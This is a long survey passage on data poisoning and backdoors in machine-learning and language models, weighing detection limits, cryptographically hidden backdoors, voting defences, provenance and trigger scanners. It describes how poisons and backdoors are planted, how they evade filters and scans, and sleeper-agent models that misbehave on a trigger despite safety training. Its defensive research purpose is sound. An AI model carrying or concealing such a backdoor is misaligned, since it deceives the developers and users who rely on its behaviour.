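In the second test, the assumption failed at first. The dataset contained 2,500 poisons, so a random half contained about 1,250, which was already more than the backdoor needed, so adding another changed nothing. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero, and ranking examples by it gave an AUROC of only 0.61. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99. They diagnosed the problem by plotting the outputs for the poisons, but a real defender wouldn't know which examples were poisons.

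The output must rise somewhere between 0 and $p$ poisons, but the detector measures the rise only near one point in that range. A very small attack could cause the opposite problem. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisons created a backdoor and 100 did not, so if a dataset held 250, random halves with about 125 each might show little effect. A defender could try subsets of several sizes, but each size requires another 100,000 models. Training those models on half the data takes as much computation as 50,000 full training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

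### A proof for detectors that assume nothing

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In plain words, no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the number of distinct data points that could occur is very small.

In their setting, clean examples come from a probability distribution $P_0$ and poisons from another distribution $P_b$. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $N$ examples from $P_0$ or from the mixture

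$$P_1 = (1-\gamma)P_0 + \gamma P_b$$

where $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate. The detector has to determine which of the two it was. Its error probability $\alpha$ must stay below a chosen limit for every allowed pair of distributions, and $\alpha = 0.5$ is no better than guessing. The result holds even if the defender knows $P_0$ exactly, so it also covers defenders who have only a clean sample or only the trained model.

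The allowed pairs are very different from each other. Their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, is at least $1-\beta$ for some small $\beta$. Let $|\mathcal{X}|$ be the size of the data alphabet, meaning the number of different examples that could occur. When it is large, the defender needs at least about

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

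examples. With an infinite alphabet, no amount of data is enough. The table uses $\beta = 0.001$ and an error probability of 10%.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | About $10^{6}$ | $10^{1}$ |
| Adult (census records) | About $10^{22}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Handwritten digits | About $10^{1,888}$ | $10^{942}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | About $10^{7,398}$ | $10^{3,697}$ |
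| ImageNet | About $10^{362,508}$ | $10^{181,252}$ |

For documents of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives about $10^{2,498}$ documents.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of the $|\mathcal{X}|$ possibilities, while the attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of them and draws all poisons from that set. Every poison is also a possible clean example, so no single one looks suspicious. The only clue is that poisons repeat sooner, because they come from a smaller set. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only once the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of possibilities, and until then the defender has no evidence.

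Pichler and colleagues also have a positive result. A detector exists whenever

$$\alpha > 2|\mathcal{X}| \exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|\mathcal{X}|^2}\right)$$

With ten possible examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as in the table, about 26,500 examples are enough for detection. With a hundred possible examples, the formula requires about 3.8 million. Poisons that could never occur in clean data can also be detected, however many possible examples there are.

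The impossibility result is a worst-case statement. Real photographs are not spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels, and a defender who can rule out most distributions faces an easier problem. The theorem also doesn't require the poisons to affect the model, so some of the attacks it covers would be harmless.

The researchers give a small example in which the attack works. Their detector projects two-dimensional data onto one line and checks whether the projected points have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can move the poisons without changing that distribution. Replacing half of 150 examples with such poisons shifted the classifier's decision boundary, and the detector did not flag the change. A test along a different line might have detected the attack, but an attacker who knew of that test could have adapted to it too.

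Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. They also criticise most published defences for reporting results only on backdoored models, which hides how often a detector wrongly flags a clean one.

### Room to learn a second rule

For an attack to work, the model must be able to learn both the correct rule and the attacker's. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures this ability by memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a type of model can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying all ordinary inputs correctly.

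Suppose a linear classifier receives inputs with $d$ coordinates, but clean data vary in only $s$ directions. Clean data then do not constrain the weights for the remaining $d-s$ directions, and the capacity is at least $d-s$. An attacker can use one of the unused directions as a trigger. The two-parameter model used earlier to explain sparse poisoning has the same weakness, because measurements without the trigger never affect $\phi$.

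Manoj and Blum proved that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity is at least one. Their setting assumes that the poisons are mislabelled, the trigger doesn't change an input's true class, and the learner chooses any model that fits all the training data. The number of poisons needed depends on the complexity of the model type and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. This fits the experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisons was enough for simple backdoors.

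Some problems leave a model no spare capacity for learning a backdoor. For example, if a linear classifier's clean data can fall anywhere in a solid region, and the trigger can't move inputs outside it, any change to the decision boundary misclassifies some clean data. Large neural networks do have spare capacity, because they can fit many peculiar examples. Developers can't simply remove that ability, because models also use it to learn rare but genuine facts.

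Manoj and Blum also connect filtering with robust learning, which means training a model that no trigger in a given set can fool. If the learner knows that set, and if poisons make up a limited share of the data, an algorithm for either problem can be turned into an algorithm for the other. Under these assumptions, a way to train safely on poisoned data without identifying the poisons would therefore provide a way to filter them.

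### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A defender who can't identify the poisons might examine the finished model instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can also fail, though for a more powerful attacker. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm can then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

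One backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for another part, and gives the attacker's answer only if it is. A customer who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from a model without the backdoor. Someone who reads the model's parameters might still notice the signature check.

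The other construction withstands inspection of the parameters. It applies to a simple network of the form

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest firm draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

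This protection depends on limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that condition. Its networks begin with a fixed random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ whole-number inputs into $m$ values, and later layers can neither greatly enlarge nor greatly shrink differences. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ of ones and minus ones, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, even though the inputs are quite different.

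With strong compression, backdoored models have almost the same distribution as honest ones, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. Honest random matrices also have vectors that work as backdoors, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody has a feasible way to find them. Almost the only difference between a planted backdoor and a natural one is that the attacker knows the planted vector, because they chose it first.

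*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to a wider range of models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that its method is far from practical and that even the models without a backdoor have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

None of these results applies directly to an attacker who can only plant data. Goldwasser's white-box attacker, who must deceive a customer with full access to the parameters, and Bogdanov's attacker both train on exactly the data the customer supplied and tamper only with the random numbers, so the data contain no poisons for a filter to find. A person who plants web pages controls some of the examples but not the random numbers or the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because spectral defences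 can expose it. Adaptive attacks have since evaded several such defences, but this is much weaker than a proof that no efficient test could work.

### Where detection remains possible

Some general results favour the defender. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who receives one input and must decide whether it contains a trigger. If the attacker can choose the trigger freely, the original and backdoored models are symmetric, because they disagree on a few inputs and the defender has no way to tell which model was altered. The researchers break this symmetry by choosing the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the original model.

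The defender can then use the model's answers to ordinary inputs to predict its answer to the suspicious input, and check whether the actual answer differs. This works if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs relative to the complexity of the model type. Large neural networks are so complex that the guarantee may have little practical use, and real attackers choose their own triggers.

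Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, rely on two other assumptions. The defender has a trusted clean version of the dataset, and the attack works. Their test compares a model trained on the clean data with one trained on the suspect data. For an input $x$ and each possible label $y$, it calculates how plausible each model finds that label, as p-values $p_1(x,y)$ and $p_2(x,y)$. The test then computes

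$$\max_y \min\big(p_1(x,y),\, p_2(x,y)\big)$$

A low value means that no label is plausible under both models. If a trigger makes the suspect model classify a military jet as an airliner with high confidence, only "military jet" will still be plausible under the clean model. On CIFAR-10 images with a patch as the trigger, the test missed about 1.2% of the triggered images and flagged about 1.6% of the clean ones. It missed 9% in a test against gradient matching.

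This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pichler and colleagues, which also covers poisons that have no effect. But a developer who already has a clean version of all the data could train on that, so the test is more useful for checking whether someone has tampered with a new copy of a trusted dataset. Its guarantee covers attacks that alter existing examples but not attacks that add new ones, such as planting web pages.

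A defender can also shrink the alphabet by ignoring most of each document. Sorting documents only by language, month of publication and broad category of website leaves perhaps a few thousand possibilities instead of $10^{5,000}$. A sudden rise in the number of documents in one of these groups could reveal a large batch of planted pages, even if their text looks ordinary. A few hundred pages spread over many sites and months would probably not change the counts enough to notice.

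## Whether the attacker has a structural advantage

A few hundred poisoned pages spread over many sites can escape most of the filters that researchers have tried, but researchers may invent better ones. An attacker's advantage is structural only if it remains when both sides are competent and know all the published methods. The advantage attackers gained from expired domains was temporary, because whoever distributes a list of image addresses can add a record of what each image should contain. The attacker's fifty photographs of cats in hats are a harder case, because no filter that receives only the photographs could distinguish them from innocent ones.

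### The argument for the attacker

The case that attackers will stay ahead of detection has five premises:

1. A fixed number of poisons may be enough, however large the corpus grows.
2. The defender has to screen every document, while the attacker writes only a few hundred.
3. Researchers publish their defences, so attackers can design poisons to pass them.
4. Some poisons look ordinary to both readers and filters.
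5. The attacker needs only one success, while the defender has to stop every attack.

If all five claims are true, a growing corpus makes detection harder without making the attack harder. But there is a serious objection to each claim.

The evidence that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough comes from simple behaviours in models with at most 13 billion parameters. For the more harmful behaviour that Hu and colleagues tested, 250 documents were not enough. Nobody has shown how the number needed for that kind of attack grows with the corpus.

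A defender can screen the whole corpus by scoring it with a small model, which takes well under 1% of the training computation. The defender needs to catch only enough poisons that too few remain for the attack to work, although the attacker can respond by planting more.

Publishing a method does not reveal how a particular developer uses it. The loss filter worked much better against Koh and colleagues' attack when they had guessed the training method wrongly. Secrecy helps less when the filters a developer might use share an assumption, as the four that Qi and colleagues evaded did.

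Ordinary-looking poisons exist, but they tend to have other weaknesses. Hu and colleagues' poisons read like technical documentation, but they numbered half a million. The answers in Phantom Transfer looked harmless, but they had to make up a large share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues used only 250 documents, but these were full of random tokens. An attacker who plants poisons on the web would want them to be few, look ordinary, survive later training and cause serious harm. The main open question is whether one attack can do all of this. Attackers are closer to it in fine-tuning, where Furukawa and Oprea extracted other users' questions with just 50 ordinary-looking exchanges.

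The last premise is strongest when there are many attackers. If 100 of them try independently and each has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A backdoor does no damage until its trigger reaches the model at a time when the model can do harm. Using the backdoor may also expose it. In several experiments, investigators traced nearly all the poisons from a single misclassified input.

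### The value of moving second

Anthropic took the opposite view in its October 2025 post about the 250-document experiments. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisons before the defender inspects the dataset and the model trained on it.

Let $S(a,d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. It is always true that

$$\max_a \min_d S(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a S(a,d)$$

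If the attacker commits first, the defender can pick the best response to that attack. The defender therefore does at least as well as it would by committing first, provided that it can tell what the attacker did.

Suppose there are two attacks and two filters, each filter stops a different attack, and the developer can run only one filter. If the developer announces the filter in advance, the attacker uses the other attack and always succeeds. If the attacker goes first and the developer can tell from the data which attack was used, the attacker always fails. But if the data look the same either way, the developer has to guess, and the attacker succeeds half the time. Moving second therefore helps the developer only to the extent that the developer can identify the attack from the data or the model.

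A defender who doesn't know what to look for still benefits from going second. The poisons in a stored corpus can't change, so the defender can keep testing the corpus, including with methods invented after the poisons were written. For example, an attacker who planted pages in 2023 could not have tested them against a filter published in 2026.

This argument has limits. Defenders may not have a new test until the model has been in use for months, and attackers can plant new pages in time for the next crawl. A defender who runs many tests will also find many suspicious patterns that are due to chance. Anthropic used the argument fairly narrowly, to explain why publishing the results would help defenders more than attackers, which can be true even if attackers are ahead overall.

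### What the attacker cannot control

One of Anthropic's two further reasons for optimism is that attackers have always been limited less by the number of poisons they need than by the difficulty of getting any into the training data. Graf and colleagues' estimate of how few comments end up in a corpus supports this, although attackers could make up for the low rate by automating their comments.

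The poisons' effect also has to survive post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. The evidence is mixed. Most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted disappeared after fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only after a trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and training against misbehaviour made them harder to detect.

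Attackers also usually can't see a developer's filters or training settings. The learning rate strongly affects how many poisons an attack needs, so an attacker who doesn't know it has to plant enough for the worst case, which gives filters more to find. Open corpora such as FineWeb reduce the uncertainty about filtering, because anyone can run the filters used to build them.

### Outvoting the poisons

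All of these arguments concern finding poisons. Detection failures would matter much less if a model could tolerate the poisons that a filter missed.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The defence splits the training data into $k$ separate groups, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A calculation on each example alone, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines its group, so adding one poisoned example changes only one group and at most one vote.

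Suppose nine models look at a photograph of a traffic sign, and seven vote "stop" while two vote "speed limit". Two poisons can change at most two votes, which would leave "stop" ahead by five to four. Three could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe from

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisons, apart from a small correction for ties. Deleting an example counts the same as adding one, and altering an example counts as two changes because the altered version may join a different group.

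The guarantee holds whatever the poisons look like, so it covers clean-label poisons and identical copies of ordinary data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without the poisons. The defender can calculate $\rho$ without a clean dataset. If the data contain at most $\rho$ poisons, the models would have given the same answer without them.

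The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of training examples an attacker could add or delete with at least half of the test images still provably classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
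| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Voting lowers accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10, the vote was right about 70% of the time, while ordinary networks can reach about 95%. Using more models raises the largest possible guarantee, $k/2$, but makes each model worse. On the two harder datasets, the extra models lowered the guarantee because they disagreed more often.

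The loss of accuracy is much smaller when the models can share data that the attacker can't change. In a second version of the method, the attacker can change labels but not images, so every model can use features learned from all the unlabelled images. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for at least half of the test images it could withstand 392 false labels. Web pretraining has no such trusted data, because the attacker writes the text itself.

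### Voting with language models

A developer would need at least 500 models to guarantee an answer against 250 poisons. If the corpus has a trillion tokens, each model gets 2 billion. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 100 million parameters, whereas the whole corpus would suit one with 50 billion. Running the 500 small models would take about as much compute as running the large one, but each would be far less capable, and voting would not make up for most of what they had failed to learn.

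In practice, the vote might withstand many more than 250 poisons. The guarantee assumes that one poison can take over a model, but in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few. If it takes about 250 poisons to take over a model, however much clean text is in its training data, the attacker has to place 250 in each of 251 groups, or about 63,000 in total. This is only a rough estimate, because Souly and colleagues did not test models as small as 100 million parameters. But it suggests that the near-constant number can also help the defender, because splitting the data multiplies the number of poisons needed.

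Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the vote to generated text. Text is harder than labels because changing one token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Many changes are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between stability, where no token changes, and validity, where the model avoids a particular harmful output.

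Suppose nine models vote on the first word of an answer, and five choose "You", four choose "To" and none chooses a harmful word. One poison could make "To" win, so the answer is not stable. An attacker would need at least three to make the harmful word win, because it has to overtake both of the others. Ghitu and Wicker calculate how many poisons the harmful word needs to win. For an agent that chooses which software tool to call, they could guarantee validity even if an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

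These guarantees cover fine-tuning, where models can start from the same pretrained parameters, but not poisons in the pretraining data. Running many models for every answer is also slow, which Ghitu and Wicker describe as an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

Other ways of dividing the data might improve the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better guarantees by using each example to train several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisons among $N$ examples. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model is trained in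 the most data-efficient way.

More data lets the defender tolerate more poisons when a skill takes few examples to learn. But $N/n$ has little meaning for a fact that appears in only a handful of documents, because adding unrelated documents does not add evidence for the fact. An attacker can choose to poison rare knowledge, where there is little clean evidence.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

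*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach as similar to washing one's hands. Washing removes germs that people can't see, and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$, meaning that results wrap around after $n-1$. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate

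$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

The random number cancels out, so the answer is still $x + y$. Working modulo $n = 10$, with $x = 3$, $y = 4$ and $u = 5$, the program adds 3 and 5 to get 8, subtracts 5 from 4 to get 9, and adds 8 and 9 to get 7. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

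The same idea can remove a backdoor from a model that is accurate on most inputs. If the correct answers follow a linear function $f$, then $f(x) = f(x - r) + f(r)$ for any $r$. A defender can therefore choose a suitable random $r$ and add the model's answers on $x - r$ and $r$, instead of querying the $x$ that the attacker prepared. Goldwasser and colleagues proved guarantees for answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees. These defences only query the model, so they work even when cryptography hides the backdoor completely.

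The method needs a known mathematical relationship between the right answers to different inputs, and nobody knows one for photographs of dogs or requests to write a program. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real models.

For language models, the nearest practical equivalent is more training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continued training on clean data worked well against some attacks but does not protect against all, and it needs trusted data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes training a model to behave well while its internal activations are deliberately disturbed. This improved backdoor removal without requiring the trigger, but the evidence is limited to the models tested. Neither method comes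 with the guarantee that a vote provides.

### Recording where data came from

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. It might help distinguish an attacker's photographs of cats in hats from innocent ones, even when the two look alike.

Some records are easy to keep, such as a cryptographic hash of each image in a dataset distributed as a list of addresses. The hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so someone who buys an expired domain can't substitute new images without failing the check. Images that a site has resized for innocent reasons would also fail, so strict checking loses some clean data. For Wikipedia, a developer could accept only edits that have stood for several days, which gives moderators time to revert vandalism.

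Records of origin also help after an attack, because a developer who finds one poisoned document can look for others from the same contributor, even if their text has nothing in common. Developers can also limit how much any one source contributes, although an attacker may respond by opening more accounts or posting on more sites.

Knowing where a text came from doesn't reveal its author's intentions. A comment on a respectable news site usually appears in a crawl under the site's address, so judging text by its web address would give the comment the site's reputation. Tracking individual commenters across the web would be difficult and would intrude on their privacy. Refusing text from unknown authors would exclude many people whose dialects and experiences are already rare in training data.

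Developers can also keep records of finished models. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without any poisoned data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that other AI agents could spot such edits, but needed to compare the model with its original parameters to do so reliably. These edits make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters broadly. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

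This comparison detects tampering that happens after training, but not a backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining data, because the original parameters would already contain it.

### Scanning the finished model

False alarms are much less of a problem when a developer examines the model instead of its data. A developer has a billion documents but only one model to approve, so a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models could still be useful. The difficulty is finding the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that someone who relies on testing would have to guess it.

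Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to narrow the guesses. Models tend to memorise the poisons that gave them a backdoor. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings.
2. Collect phrases that recur in the output, since these may include the trigger.
3. Test each phrase for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt has little connection with the phrase inside the network, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would otherwise have written.
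4. Flag the model if one of the ten highest-ranked phrases changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false positives.

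Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises using its backdoor scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs access to the model's parameters and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, and the scanner's prompts may be less likely to make a model reproduce a few hundred poisoned web pages from pretraining. They warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the defender.

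Triggers based on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. The test used one sampling setting rather than the full scanner, but it shows that a model can have a backdoor and rarely generate text related to it.

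Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test methods for defenders who know which behaviour worries them but not what triggers it. Three methods that use gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such strings can make many clean models misbehave too. A simpler method, which tried candidates one by one and ranked them by attack success rate, put the true trigger first in 14 of 28 cases.

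That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers had added the true trigger to the list of about 24,000 candidates. Testing that many single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million model runs. Testing every pair would take about 86 billion, and a trigger can be much longer than two tokens. In some models, so many random tokens caused the misbehaviour that a high rank did not help identify the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a model as suspicious, so a developer could reject it without knowing the trigger.

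A backdoor can also spread beyond what the attacker intended. A model trained to respond to phrases about one American president also responded to the names of two others, in some cases 97% of the time. This spread makes semantic triggers easier to find by accident but harder to identify exactly. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the kind of situation that triggers it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

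Two other approaches draw on the model itself instead of guessing the trigger from outside. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses further training to get a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it is in use. In controlled tests, these classifiers achieved an AUROC above 0.99 at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The defender doesn't need to find the trigger in advance, because the classifiers are already running when the attacker uses it. But the sleeper agents' behaviours in those tests were deliberately planted and fairly simple, so a subtler backdoor might be harder to recognise.

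### How the balance depends on the data

Attackers probably have the advantage over detection in web pretraining. Anyone can publish a page, clean text varies widely, and even a good filter would flag far more clean documents than poisons. The defences with guarantees reduce the model's capability too much. But attackers have little control over what enters the corpus, and the harmful backdoors tested so far have needed many more than 250 documents. Post-training and scans of the finished model give the developer further chances to stop an attack. One set of planted pages can reach several developers, though, so an attacker may tolerate a low chance of success with each.

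Attackers are better placed when developers buy or crowdsource fine-tuning data. Fifty to 90 poisoned examples can be enough, there is less later training that could weaken their effect, and a dishonest supplier may control the whole dataset, leaving no clean majority for a filter to learn from. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Some developers also fine-tune agents on records of what a stronger agent did on live websites, which gives the owners of those websites a way to poison the data.

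The defender has more options in this setting too. Examining a few thousand examples with gradients or a strong language model takes little compute, and suppliers are identifiable and under contract. A developer could also adapt partition aggregation by training one model on each supplier's data, so that a supplier who poisoned all of its examples would control only one vote. This would work for a dozen companies with known owners, but not for an open website where one person can create a hundred accounts.

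Small curated sets favour the defender most. A person who spends one minute on each example can read 1,000 in about 17 hours, and the developer can choose authors it trusts. Reading the whole set may also reveal a pattern across examples, such as biographical details that together fit Hitler. The main dangers are a dishonest insider and data written by another model. Careful reading may not help with model-written data because of subliminal learning, so the developer would have to know which model wrote the data and whether that model can be trusted.
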